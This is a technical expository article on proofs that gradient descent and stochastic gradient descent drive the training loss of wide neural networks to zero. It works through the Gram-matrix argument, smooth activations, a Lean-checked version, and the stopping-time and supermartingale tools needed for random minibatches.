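# Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Over-Parameterised Neural Networks

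## The Gram-matrix proof for full-batch gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual method for training neural networks. A network has many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a loss function measures how far its predictions are from the correct answers on a set of training examples. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Computing that direction exactly requires a pass over all n training examples, so SGD instead uses a small random subset, called a minibatch, at each step. The word "stochastic" refers to this random choice.

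Convergence here means that the training loss goes to zero, so the network fits every training example exactly. How well it does on new examples is a separate question. Even convergence on the training set was hard to prove for a long time, because a neural network's loss is not convex and a descent method could in principle get stuck far from a good fit. In experiments it usually does not. Zhang and colleagues found in 2016 that over-parameterised networks, which have many more weights than training examples, reach zero training loss even on random labels. The surplus of weights explains why an exact fit exists, but not why gradient descent finds one.

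*Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) gives a short convergence proof for networks with one hidden layer trained by full-batch gradient descent, which uses all n examples at every step. Much of the later work on minibatches reuses parts of this proof.

### The network, the loss and the two algorithms

The network has a single hidden layer of m neurons, and m is its width. For an input x, a vector of d numbers, the output is

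f(x) = (1/√m) Σₛ aₛ σ(wₛ·x), with s running from 1 to m.

Here wₛ is the weight vector of neuron s, aₛ is its output weight and σ is the activation function. Du and colleagues take σ to be the rectified linear unit (ReLU), σ(z) = max(z, 0). Each wₛ starts as an independent standard Gaussian vector, and each aₛ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Training changes only the wₛ. The inputs have unit norm, and the labels yᵢ are bounded in absolute value by a constant.

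The factor 1/√m keeps the initial output at order one for any width, because a sum of m terms with random signs has size about √m. It also makes the gradient with respect to any single neuron small, of order 1/√m.

The residual r is the vector of prediction errors, rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ, and the squared loss is L = ½‖r‖². Its gradient is ∇L = Σᵢ rᵢ∇f(xᵢ), where ∇ is the derivative with respect to all trained weights. Full-batch gradient descent subtracts η∇L from the weights at each step, where η is the learning rate. SGD draws a random batch of b examples, sums rᵢ∇f(xᵢ) over the batch, and multiplies by n/b. The result equals ∇L on average over the draw, but generally not on any given step.

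With full-batch gradient descent, only the initial weights are random, and they determine the whole path of training. The proof below uses this throughout.

### From gradients to the Gram matrix

The argument is cleanest for gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights w obey dw/dt = −∇L. By the chain rule the prediction on xᵢ changes at the rate ∇f(xᵢ)·dw/dt, which is −Σⱼ (∇f(xᵢ)·∇f(xⱼ)) rⱼ. The labels do not move, so the residual obeys

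dr/dt = −K r, where Kᵢⱼ = ∇f(xᵢ)·∇f(xⱼ).

The n-by-n matrix K is the Gram matrix, also known as the neural tangent kernel matrix. Its entry Kᵢⱼ measures how much correcting the error on example j shifts the prediction on example i. In the ReLU network, neuron s is active on x if wₛ·x ≥ 0, and Kᵢⱼ is xᵢ·xⱼ times the fraction of neurons that are active on both xᵢ and xⱼ. The weights affect K only by determining which neurons are active on each example.

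A Gram matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Writing λmin(K) for the smallest one,

d‖r‖²/dt = −2 rᵀK r ≤ −2 λmin(K) ‖r‖².

If λmin(K) stays above a positive constant, the loss therefore falls exponentially fast. The same fact has a version without any time in it. Since ∇L = Σᵢ rᵢ∇f(xᵢ), the squared length of the gradient is

‖∇L‖² = rᵀK r ≥ λmin(K) ‖r‖² = 2 λmin(K) L.

This is a Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality, which bounds the squared gradient norm from below by a constant times the loss. Where it holds with a positive constant, the gradient can be zero only if the loss is zero, so that region contains no bad local minima or saddle points.

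Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2021), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, argue that this inequality, rather than convexity, is the right tool for over-parameterised models. The exact fits of such a model typically form a curved surface. The minimisers of a convex function form a convex set, so the loss is generally not convex even in a tiny neighbourhood of a perfect fit. They also prove a partial converse. If λmin(K) = 0 at some setting of the weights, then for some choice of labels the gradient vanishes there while the loss is positive. The rank of K cannot exceed the number of weights, so K always has a zero eigenvalue when the model has fewer weights than examples.

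We still need to prove that λmin(K) stays bounded away from zero during training. This is difficult because K changes with the weights.

### The proof, step by step

Du and colleagues begin with the limiting Gram matrix K∞, the expectation of K over the random starting weights. Its entries are

K∞ᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ × P(w·xᵢ ≥ 0 and w·xⱼ ≥ 0), for a standard Gaussian vector w,

and λ₀ denotes its smallest eigenvalue. The matrix depends on the inputs alone. Neither the labels nor the width enters.

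**Step 1. λ₀ is positive when no two inputs are parallel.** For each input x, let φ(x) be the function that maps a weight vector w to x if w·x ≥ 0 and to the zero vector otherwise. K∞ is the matrix of inner products of these functions, so it is positive definite exactly when they are linearly independent. Suppose Σᵢ αᵢφ(xᵢ) = 0. Each φ(xᵢ) jumps by xᵢ across the plane w·xᵢ = 0 and is constant on either side. Because no two inputs are parallel, these planes are all different, so the i-th plane contains a point that lies on none of the others. In a small enough ball around that point, every term except the i-th is constant. The i-th plane cuts the ball in half, and the average of the sum over each half is zero. Subtracting one average from the other cancels the constant terms and leaves αᵢxᵢ = 0, so αᵢ = 0. This holds for every i, so the functions are linearly independent.

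λ₀ can be positive but very small. Two unit inputs at an angle θ are both on the active side of a random neuron with probability (π − θ)/2π, so K∞ has ½ on the diagonal and cos θ·(π − θ)/2π off it. λ₀ is ½ when the inputs are at a right angle, but roughly 0.018 when θ = 0.1 radians, or about six degrees. The width required by the final theorem grows like 1/λ₀⁴, so it is about half a million times larger for the nearly identical pair than for the pair at a right angle.

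**Step 2: K starts near its limit.** At the start, each entry of K is an average of m independent bounded terms, one per neuron. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far such an average is from its mean, so with probability at least 1 − δ every entry is within about √(log(n/δ)/m) of its limit. Summing the squared errors over the n² entries shows that K(0) differs from K∞ by at most λ₀/4 in spectral norm once m is of order (n²/λ₀²) log(n/δ). The smallest eigenvalue of K(0) is then at least ¾λ₀. The rest of the proof requires a larger m.

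**Step 3: K changes little while every neuron stays near its start.** Suppose each wₛ remains within a distance R of its starting value. K changes only if some neuron flips, going from active to inactive on some input or back. A neuron can flip on xᵢ only if it started close to the boundary, with |wₛ(0)·xᵢ| < R. The number wₛ(0)·xᵢ is a standard Gaussian, so this has probability at most 2R/√(2π). The expected change in any entry of K is therefore at most 4R/√(2π). Summing over n² entries and applying Markov's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

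‖K − K(0)‖ ≤ 4n²R / (√(2π) δ).

A radius R = cδλ₀/n², with c a small constant, keeps this below λ₀/4 and so keeps λmin(K) above λ₀/2. The bound holds for all weights within the radius at once, because a neuron that starts outside the boundary strip cannot flip, whichever way it moves within that radius. The proof needs a bound that holds for all these weights because the trained weights depend on the starting weights, so a bound for one fixed displacement would not cover them.

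**Step 4: if K stays well-conditioned, the neurons barely move.** Assume λmin(K) ≥ λ₀/2 up to time t. Then ‖r(t)‖² ≤ exp(−λ₀t)‖r(0)‖². The speed of a single neuron is at most (1/√m) Σᵢ|rᵢ|, which is at most √(n/m)·‖r‖. That speed decays exponentially along with the residual, and its integral over all time is finite:

‖wₛ(t) − wₛ(0)‖ ≤ 2√n ‖r(0)‖ / (√m λ₀).

(The printed proof has exp(−λ₀t) here instead of exp(−λ₀t/2), so it loses the factor of 2, which affects only constants.) The right-hand side, R′, shrinks like 1/√m, while the radius R allowed by step 3 does not depend on m.

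**Step 5: combining steps 3 and 4.** Step 3 requires the neurons to stay close to their initial positions, but step 4 proves this using the eigenvalue bound from step 3. To avoid this circularity, we take m large enough that R′ < R. If some neuron reached distance R, the eigenvalue bound would hold until the first time this happened, so by step 4 no neuron could have moved further than R′ by then. This contradicts R′ < R, so no neuron ever reaches distance R.

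The condition R′ < R holds when m exceeds a constant times n⁵‖r(0)‖²/(λ₀⁴δ²). Markov's inequality also bounds the starting residual by ‖r(0)‖² = O(n/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ, so a width of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³) suffices. Four of the six powers of n come from the crude count of flips in step 3.

### Finite steps and the theorem

Real gradient descent takes steps of positive length, and the proof becomes an induction on the step number k. Assume that the loss has shrunk geometrically up to step k. The neurons are then still within R, and one can compare r(k+1) with r(k). Du and colleagues divide the neurons, for each input, into those that cannot flip within R and the few that might. The safe ones reproduce the linear dynamics of the flow. The others contribute an error that their small number keeps in check. The resulting bound multiplies ‖r(k)‖² by

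1 − ηλ₀ + (terms of order ηn²R/δ) + η²n².

The choice of R keeps the flip terms small. The last term arises because the step is finite, and keeping it below ηλ₀/4 requires η to be at most of order λ₀/n². The multiplier is then at most 1 − ηλ₀/2, which completes the induction.

The theorem reads as follows. Let the inputs have length one, with no two of them parallel, and let the labels be bounded. If m is at least of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³) and η is at most of order λ₀/n², then with probability at least 1 − δ over the starting weights, for every k = 0, 1, 2, …,

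‖r(k)‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ₀/2)ᵏ ‖r(0)‖².

At the largest permitted step size, reducing the loss to a fraction ε of its initial value takes on the order of (n²/λ₀²) log(1/ε) steps. The required width does not depend on ε. Li and Liang were the first to exploit the rarity of flips, in their 2018 work on two-layer networks, but they needed a width that grew as the target error shrank. They therefore could not conclude that the loss converges to zero at any finite width.

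For gradient flow, the proof also works when both layers are trained jointly. Training the output weights adds a second matrix of inner products to K. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so adding it cannot lower the smallest eigenvalue of K. The required width increases by a logarithmic factor.

Du and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,000 random points on the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions, random Gaussian labels and 100 passes of gradient descent. Wider networks converged faster, flipped a smaller share of their activation patterns and moved less from their starting weights. These trends agree with steps 3 and 4. The theorem doesn't cover these networks, because it requires a width that scales with n⁶, which is 10¹⁸ here before including constants or powers of 1/λ₀.

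Later work substantially reduced the required width, according to the survey of earlier results in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025). Jentzen and Kröger's *Convergence rates for gradient descent* (2026) generalises the setting to piecewise affine activations, with biases, several outputs and the Gaussian initialisation common in practice. Its result uses a width that grows like n⁷ when the smallest eigenvalue and the failure probability are fixed.

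### Smooth activations

Step 3 looks quite different when σ has no kink. Smooth functions such as tanh or softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), have no patterns to flip, and K depends on the weights through the derivative σ′:

Kᵢⱼ = (xᵢ·xⱼ) × the average over neurons of σ′(wₛ·xᵢ) σ′(wₛ·xⱼ).

Suppose σ′ is bounded and Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most a constant times the change in its argument. Moving every neuron by at most R then changes each entry of K by at most a constant times R. Every neuron contributes a little to this change, whereas with ReLU it comes only from the few neurons where σ′ jumps. The bound for smooth activations holds with certainty, so the proof doesn't need to estimate a probability.

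The dependence on the number of examples, n, also improves. The spectral norm of an n-by-n matrix is at most n times its largest entry, so K moves by order nR and the permitted radius is of order λ₀/n, compared with δλ₀/n² for ReLU. Putting that into R′ < R gives a width of order n⁴/λ₀⁴. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports the same n⁴ dependence for the one-hidden-layer case of its theorem. Smoothness accounts for only part of the gain. The ReLU proof sums all n² entries and applies Markov's inequality, and its authors remark that they chose the simplest inequalities available and expected sharper ones to help.

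The 2019 paper replaces the geometric argument of step 1 with the assumption that σ is analytic and not a polynomial, which makes the limiting Gram matrix positive definite for non-degenerate data. Its main subject is depth. In a plain fully connected network with H hidden layers, a disturbance in an early layer can grow by a constant factor at every later one, and the width bound contains a factor exponential in H. Residual connections, which add each layer's input back to its output, limit the growth per layer to a factor of 1 + O(1/H), and the bound becomes polynomial. These results are for full-batch gradient descent. The paper leaves SGD to future work, with the expectation that the linear rate would carry over.

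Liu and colleagues state the smooth version of step 3 using second derivatives. If the second derivatives of the outputs have spectral norm at most h throughout a ball of radius ρ around the starting weights, then K changes by at most 2ℓ√n·hρ inside the ball, where ℓ is a Lipschitz constant of the map from weights to predictions. For wide networks with a linear output layer, h is of order 1/√m, so the PL inequality still holds throughout a ball of any fixed radius once the network is wide enough.

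The ball in that statement measures the movement of all the weights together, whereas step 4 measured each neuron separately. These are consistent, because if each of m neurons moves by order 1/√m, the full weight vector moves by order one. Its starting length is about √(md), so it hardly moves relative to its size, K hardly changes, and the network behaves throughout training like its linear approximation at the starting point. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named this lazy training, and it is the lazy regime of the later proofs. They showed that essentially any parametric model whose output starts near zero trains this way after a suitable rescaling, so the effect is not specific to neural networks. Great width does not always produce it either. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) traces it to the choice of parametrisation,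 here the factor 1/√m, and points to other infinite-width limits that are not lazy and can give better models. The Gram-matrix proof therefore explains convergence in the lazy regime, but practical networks often train outside it.

### The machine-checked version

The proof combines results from probability, matrix analysis and differential equations, and an error in any hypothesis or constant could go unnoticed. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, published a computer-checked version in Lean 4, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only if every inference follows from the definitions. Zhu produced the roughly 76,600 lines of Lean with AI assistance under human supervision.

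The theorem covers a two-layer network with the same 1/√m scaling, in which both layers are trained and the biases are frozen. The activation must be differentiable and bounded, with a bounded, Lipschitz derivative. Zhu verifies these conditions in Lean for tanh; ReLU does not satisfy them. The network is initialised by drawing m/2 random neurons, duplicating each, and giving the two copies output weights +1 and −1. The copies cancel, so the network's initial output is exactly zero. This gives r(0) = −y, so the proof does not need to estimate the starting residual.

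The one condition on the data is λ₀ > 0, where λ₀ now belongs to the limiting Gram matrix of both layers. The formal proof assumes it and does not derive it from the inputs, so step 1 has no counterpart in Lean. Under explicit lower bounds on the width, with probability at least 1 − δ over the starting weights, the gradient flow exists, is unique, and satisfies

‖r(t)‖² ≤ ‖y‖² exp(−λ₀t/2).

The exponent is half the one in step 4. Zhu's concentration step bounds the smallest eigenvalue of K below by only λ₀/2 at the start of training, compared with ¾λ₀ in Du and colleagues' proof. Changes in K during training may then halve Zhu's bound to λ₀/4.

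Zhu's width condition makes the smooth form of step 3 explicit. It requires the product of n, a drift constant and the largest movement of any neuron to stay below λ₀/4. The drift constant combines the effects of changes in the activations, their derivatives and the output weights. For tanh with unit inputs, it equals 14. With labels of typical size one, the condition becomes m > 672² n⁴/λ₀⁴. For 16 random inputs in 8 dimensions, Zhu estimates λ₀ numerically at 0.048 to 0.066, which puts the required width on the order of 10¹⁵ neurons. For 32 inputs in 16 dimensions, it reaches 10¹⁶. Zhu says that no one trains networks this wide and that the value of the result lies in auditing the theory.

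Formalising the proof revealed steps that needed fuller justification. The informal bootstrap in step 5 relies on a continuity argument that is easy to accept without checking, and an earlier version of the formal proof assumed the bound on how far the neurons move. Zhu has since derived that bound by writing out the first-exit argument in full, and has also proved that the flow exists and is unique, which informal versions usually assume.

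In step 2, Zhu used a matrix form of Bernstein's inequality, which needs a bound on the variance of the random matrices. Lean required that bound as an explicit input, and the usual choice was very loose. For the 32 inputs and a fixed accuracy of 0.3, a sharper classical bound reduces the estimated width for this step from about 1.7 million neurons to between 14,000 and 18,000. Zhu has not yet added the sharper bound to the main theorem, and it would not change the headline width, because the drift condition requires a far larger one.

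The formalisation also required choosing how to measure distance between two settings of the weights, which papers tend to leave unstated. If the distance is the largest movement of any single neuron, the second derivatives of the network can have norm of order √m, and the usual Taylor argument for linearisation fails. With Euclidean distance, the norm is of order 1/√m, as in the bound of Liu and colleagues. Lean has checked the Euclidean bound, as a separate lemma with its own hypotheses, but not the √m calculation, which has been done only on paper.

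The checked theorem covers only gradient flow, which has no minibatches and no step size. Without a step size, the theorem has no counterpart to the η²n² term above. Its first-exit argument depends on the residual shrinking at every moment until the exit, but a step on a random minibatch can increase the residual.

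## What random minibatches break in the proof

A full-batch step corrects the errors on all n examples together. A minibatch step corrects the errors on only b examples, but because all the examples share weights, it also changes the predictions on the others, which can raise the total loss.

### The residual after one step

Let J be the matrix whose i-th row is ∇f(xᵢ), so that K = JJᵀ. Let P be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each example in the batch and a 0 for every other example, so that Pr keeps only the sampled errors. SGD changes the weights by −η(n/b)JᵀPr. In a model that is linear in its weights, the predictions change by J times this vector, and the new residual is

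r⁺ = r − η(n/b) K P r.

In a neural network, J also changes during the step, so the exact formula replaces the first J in JJᵀ with its average along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2018) shows this for batches of one example. In the lazy regime the average is close to J, so a linear model shows the main effect.

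The matrix KP keeps the b columns of K that belong to the batch and has zeros elsewhere. Its rank is at most b, so a single step cannot reduce the residual in every direction. A step can also increase the residual. To first order in η, the squared residual changes by −2η(n/b) rᵀKPr, whose sign depends on the symmetric part of KP, (KP + PK)/2. This symmetric part has a block of zeros for the examples outside the batch. If K has a nonzero entry between one of those examples and an example in the batch, the symmetric part has a negative eigenvalue, even when K is positive definite.

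Only the average over batches restores K. Each example enters the batch with probability b/n, so (n/b)P averages to the identity and r⁺ averages to the full-batch update. The squared residual averages to

E‖r⁺‖² = ‖r‖² − 2η rᵀKr + η²(n/b)² E‖KPr‖².

The last term exceeds its full-batch counterpart, η²‖Kr‖², by the variance that the sampling adds.

### An example with two data points

Take a linear model with n = 2, b = 1 and η = 0.1. Let K have 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it, so the two gradients have length 1 and are nearly parallel. Let r = (1, −2), so the first prediction is 1 too high and the second 2 too low. The squared residual is 5.

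If SGD draws the first example, it lowers the first prediction by 0.2 and the second by 0.18. The second was already too low, and the squared residual rises to 5.39. A smaller learning rate would not prevent this increase, because rᵀKPr is −0.8 for this draw and the first-order change in the squared residual is positive for every η. If SGD draws the second example, both predictions go up and the squared residual falls to 4.41. The mean of the two outcomes is 4.90, compared with 4.74 for full-batch descent.

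At r = (1, −1) the mean also rises. Either draw raises the squared residual from 2 to 2.03, while a full-batch step reduces it to 1.96. The mean after one stochastic step is 2 − 0.4η + 7.24η², which is below 2 only if η is less than about 0.055. Full-batch descent on this model lowers the loss for any η up to 1.05, so requiring the mean to fall from every starting residual reduces the permitted learning rate by a factor of 19.

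The comparison is less severe for the ReLU network of Du and colleagues. The entries of K are at most 1 in absolute value, so the noise term is at most η²n²‖r‖² for any batch size. A learning rate of order λ₀/n² therefore makes the mean contract when K is held fixed, and their full-batch theorem already requires a rate of that order.

*The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion* (Sankararaman, De and colleagues, 2020) studies the same interference between examples. In their definition, a set of losses has gradient confusion bound c if the inner product of any two of their gradients is at least −c. For the squared loss this inner product is rᵢrⱼKᵢⱼ, which is −1.8 at r = (1, −2). At r = (1, 2) it is +1.8, and either draw reduces both errors. If all the gradients are orthogonal, the confusion is zero and SGD splits into a separate descent on each example.

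They prove that if each loss is smooth and satisfies a PL inequality with constant μ, SGD with a constant learning rate converges geometrically to a neighbourhood of the minimum. Their bound on the remaining loss stays at or above cn/2μ however small the learning rate is, because they use a single c for the whole run. In a model that can fit every example, rᵢrⱼKᵢⱼ shrinks along with the loss, so the confusion shrinks too.

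Sankararaman and colleagues also show that, at a Gaussian initialisation, a given confusion bound is more likely to hold in wider networks and less likely to hold in deeper ones. For arbitrary fixed data, this result covers only values of c above 4. Increasing the width does not remove the interference under the 1/√m scaling either, because K then tends to K∞, whose off-diagonal entries depend only on the inputs.

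### Measuring the distance to a perfect fit

Part of the trouble comes from the choice of the squared residual as the measure of progress. If K is positive definite, a linear model has weights that fit every example exactly, and the squared distance from the current weights to the nearest such weights is r·K⁻¹r. For a batch that contains only example i, the update gives

r⁺·K⁻¹r⁺ = r·K⁻¹r − α(2 − αKᵢᵢ) rᵢ², with α = ηn.

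In the two-point example, α is 2η and Kᵢᵢ is 1, so the squared distance falls by 4η(1 − η)rᵢ². It falls whichever point is drawn, as long as η is below 1 and the error at that point is not zero. The table starts from r = (1, −2).

| Learning rate and draw | New residual | Squared residual | r·K⁻¹r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, −2) | 5.00 | 45.26 |
| η = 0.1, first example | (0.80, −2.18) | 5.39 | 44.90 |
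| η = 0.1, second example | (1.36, −1.60) | 4.41 | 43.82 |
| η = 0.5, first example | (0, −2.90) | 8.41 | 44.26 |
| η = 0.5, second example | (2.80, 0) | 7.84 | 41.26 |

At η = 0.5 every draw raises the loss but brings the weights closer to a perfect fit. The weights that fit example i form a hyperplane, and the step moves at right angles to it. With α = 1 the step lands on the hyperplane, and the method is the randomised Kaczmarz method for linear equations. Strohmer and Vershynin proved the first bound on its expected rate of convergence in *A randomized Kaczmarz algorithm with exponential convergence*.

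Their proof uses Pythagoras' theorem. The solution lies on the hyperplane of every equation, so projecting onto any one of them reduces the squared distance to the solution by exactly the squared length of the step. If the gradients have length one, the squared distance after a step is, on average over the random draw, at most 1 − λmin(K)/n times its previous value. This factor is 0.95 in the example. *Faster randomized block Kaczmarz algorithms* (2019) identifies the method with SGD, and its rate for a general step contains the factor α(2 − α). This is positive for α between 0 and 2, which gives the limit of 1 on η in the example. Dai and Schön (2014), in *On the exponential convergence of the Kaczmarz algorithm*, cite convergence rates over the same range for the older version of the method, which takes the equations in a fixed order.

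SGD therefore converges in the two-point example at η = 0.1, although the mean squared residual rises at r = (1, −1). At that point the squared distance is 20, and either draw reduces it to 19.64. The squared residual is at most λmax(K) times the squared distance, so it must also go to zero.

In a network, the weights that fit one example form a curved surface, and K changes from step to step. Let w* be weights that fit all the data. In a linear model, ∇f(xᵢ)·(w − w*) equals rᵢ exactly. In a smooth network, the two differ by an error of order ‖w − w*‖². If rᵢ is smaller than this error, a step on example i can move the weights away from w*. The distance to w* still contracts on average when w is close enough to w* and K is well-conditioned, but the proof must show that the weights stay where both conditions hold.

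A fixed order of batches would remove the randomness. In *Gram-Gauss-Newton Method*, Cai, Gao and colleagues (2019) analyse a second-order method that cycles through the batches and multiplies each batch's errors by the inverse of that batch's Gram matrix. With batches of one, this is the α = 1 step in the table. From the residual (0, −2.90), alternating between the examples leaves one non-zero error, whose size is multiplied by 0.9 at each step. For a two-layer network, they compare the product of the updates over one pass with a fixed matrix built from the initial K. The width they require grows like n¹⁸/λ₀¹⁶ for minibatches, compared with n⁴/λ₀⁴ for the full-batch version.

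### Noise that vanishes with the error

The noise term in E‖r⁺‖² is at most a multiple of ‖r‖². Suppose that K has smallest eigenvalue at least λ₀/2 and entries at most 1. In the linear model,

E‖r⁺‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ₀ + η²n²)‖r‖².

If η is at most λ₀/2n², the factor is at most q = 1 − ηλ₀/2. This bound does not depend on the current loss, so the same learning rate works as the loss approaches zero.

Classical results on SGD concern gradients that remain noisy at the minimum. The noise adds a term η²s² to the right-hand side, where s² is the noise variance, and the error settles at a level proportional to η. Reaching accuracy ε then requires a learning rate of order ε and order 1/ε steps, as Sankararaman and colleagues recount. If the noise vanishes at interpolation, SGD needs only order log(1/ε) steps with a constant learning rate.

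A model that cannot fit its data shows the difference. It has one weight w and predicts w on two examples with labels 0 and 2. The best weight is 1, where r = (1, −1) and the full gradient is zero, but each single-example gradient is non-zero. With η = 0.1, the next step moves w to 0.8 or 1.2, and in the long run w fluctuates around 1 with variance 1/9. Every entry of K is 1 here, so its smallest eigenvalue is zero.

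Whether the noise vanishes also affects how far the weights move. Noise of fixed size can eventually carry them out of any ball, whereas noise that shrinks geometrically gives a path of finite expected length. But that conclusion assumes the contraction, which in a network holds only inside the ball around the starting weights where K stays well-conditioned.

### The circular argument and the biased batch

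Step 5 of the full-batch proof resolved the circular dependence between a short path and a lower bound on K because the loss was certain to decay until the weights first left the ball. With minibatches, the loss decays only on average over the next batch. Repeating the bound over many steps requires averaging over all earlier batches too, and some sequences of batches may already have taken the weights to points where K is singular.

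Averaging only over runs that never leave the ball changes the distribution of the batches. In the two-point example at r = (1, −2), a step on the first example moves the weights by 0.2 and a step on the second moves them by 0.4. Suppose the ball has radius 0.3 around the current weights. Any run that stays in the ball must draw the first example now, so among these runs the squared residual after one step is always 5.39, although its unconditional mean is 4.90. The condition selects the shorter step, which here raises the loss. In general, once we condition on a run staying in the ball in the future, the minibatch gradient no longer averages to the full gradient.

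Stopping times avoid this bias. Let T be the first step at which the weights are outside the ball, with T infinite if they never leave. At step k, the batches drawn so far already settle whether T > k, and the next batch is still a uniform draw. Write 1{T > k} for the indicator that equals 1 if T > k and 0 otherwise. On runs where it is 1 the contraction applies, and on the others both sides of the inequality are zero:

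E[‖r(k+1)‖² 1{T > k} | the past] ≤ q‖r(k)‖² 1{T > k}.

A run that is still in the ball at step k+1 was also there at step k, so replacing 1{T > k} by 1{T > k+1} on the left can only make that side smaller. Repeating the bound from the start gives

E[‖r(k)‖² 1{T > k}] ≤ qᵏ‖r(0)‖².

This is a restricted expectation, which counts runs that have left the ball as zero and does not divide by the probability of staying. For the ball of radius 0.3, its value after one step is half of 5.39, or 2.70, which is below the unconditional mean of 4.90, as the argument requires.

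A step can begin inside the ball and end outside it, and the contraction has to hold for that step too. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi handle this with two nested regions. They stop the process when it leaves the inner region, and they choose a learning rate small enough that the last step still ends in the outer region, where their assumptions on J hold.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi adapted their argument from Tan and Vershynin's *Phase Retrieval via Randomized Kaczmarz* (2017). Phase retrieval recovers a vector x from the absolute values of its inner products with known vectors. Each measurement allows two hyperplanes, one through x and one through −x, and the algorithm projects the estimate onto the nearer one. If it picks the wrong one, the estimate can move away from x. Tan and Vershynin prove contraction on average only while the estimate is within an angle of π/8 of x, and they point out that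 one cannot simply iterate such a one-step bound. *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Adam for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same device for networks that learn to satisfy a differential equation and are trained with the optimiser Adam, stopping the process at the first step where any of several conditions fails and relying on a lower bound for the Gram matrix until then.

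### Bounding the chance of escape

The restricted bound is of little use if most runs leave the ball, so the proof also needs an upper bound on P(T < ∞). One way is to bound the expected length of the path. In the one-hidden-layer network with the 1/√m scaling, a minibatch step moves every neuron by at most (η/√m)(n/b) times the sum of |rᵢ| over the batch. The average of this quantity over the draw is at most η√(n/m)‖r‖. Let S be the sum of these per-step limits up to and including the step that leaves the ball. The restricted bound controls the mean of ‖r(k)‖ on runs with T > k by √qᵏ‖r(0)‖, and summing the geometric series gives

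E[S] ≤ 4√n ‖r(0)‖ / (√m λ₀).

The learning rate cancels because a smaller rate needs proportionally more steps. This bounds E[S] by 2R′, where R′ is the gradient-flow bound on the movement of each neuron. If any neuron reaches distance R from its start, S must be at least R, so Markov's inequality gives P(T < ∞) ≤ E[S]/R for the probability that this ever happens. The full-batch proof needed R′ < R. To keep the chance of escape below δ, this proof needs R′ ≤ δR/2, which multiplies the required width by about 4/δ².

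The bound covers infinitely many steps without a union bound, which would add up a separate failure probability for each step. If that probability were fixed, the sum would exceed 1 after finitely many steps. S already contains the whole path, so one application of Markov's inequality is enough.

Another route uses a supermartingale, a random sequence whose expected next value, given the past, is at most its present value. By the maximal inequality, a non-negative supermartingale V has probability at most V(0)/a of ever reaching a level a. The proof freezes the sequence when it first reaches a. The frozen sequence is still a supermartingale, so its mean never exceeds V(0), and the runs that have reached a by any given step contribute at least a times their probability to that mean. In the two-point example with η below 0.055, the squared residual is a supermartingale, so starting from 5,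 it has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 50.

Tan and Vershynin apply the maximal inequality to the squared distance from x, stopped when the iterate first leaves the region where contraction holds. If the initial distance is a fraction ρ of the length of x, the probability of ever leaving is at most (ρ/sin(π/8))², or 6.8% for ρ = 0.1. *Convergence of the randomized Kaczmarz method for phase retrieval* (2017), by Jeong and Güntürk, reaches a similar bound by showing that the probability of leaving times the squared exit distance is at most the initial squared distance. Jeong and Güntürk condition their expectations on the iterate not having left so far. This event depends only on past draws, so conditioning on it does not bias the next one.

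For a general nonlinear model, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi had to construct a supermartingale. Theirs combines 12‖r‖ with the average distance from the weights to many well-separated anchor points around the start. Adding a multiple of the distance from the starting weights to ‖r‖ fails for multiples of useful size, because a step taken at the start increases that distance by its full length, whatever its direction. A random sideways step barely changes the distance to a faraway point, so only the average step counts there. Since the weights can be very close to at most one anchor point at a time, the average distance grows slowly enough for the expected fall in 12‖r‖ to offset it.

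Their theorem assumes that, in a ball of radius ν‖r(0)‖/√λ, the eigenvalues of K stay between λ and Λ and J does not vary too much. In the present scaling, the learning rate must be at most about λ/(νnΛB²), where B is the largest gradient length. The restricted mean of the squared residual then contracts by a factor of 1 − ηλ/2 per step. For a model with many weights, the stated probability of leaving the ball is about 4/ν. The printed proof assumes that the weights can leave only if the residual becomes large, but they can also move far enough to leave without that happening. Allowing for this raises the constant from 4 to roughly 28 when ν is large, and the dependence on 1/ν remains.

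These arguments also give convergence on individual runs. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a run is still in the ball at step k with ‖r(k)‖² above √qᵏ‖r(0)‖² is at most √qᵏ. These probabilities have a finite sum over k. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, almost every run that never leaves the ball therefore exceeds the threshold only finitely often, so its loss goes to zero at a geometric rate.

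### What a smaller failure probability costs

Markov's inequality and the maximal inequality use only a mean, and the bounds they give worsen as powers of 1/δ, where δ is the failure probability. In the path-length bound above, reducing the chance of escape from 1% to 0.01% multiplies the required width by 10,000. In Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's theorem, the same reduction multiplies the radius of the ball by 100 and divides the permitted learning rate by 100.

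Azuma's inequality also requires a limit on the size of each step. If a supermartingale changes by at most s per step, the probability that it is at least t above its initial value after N steps is at most exp(−t²/(2Ns²)). For a failure probability δ, t therefore depends on δ through log(1/δ), which only doubles when δ falls from 1% to 0.01%.

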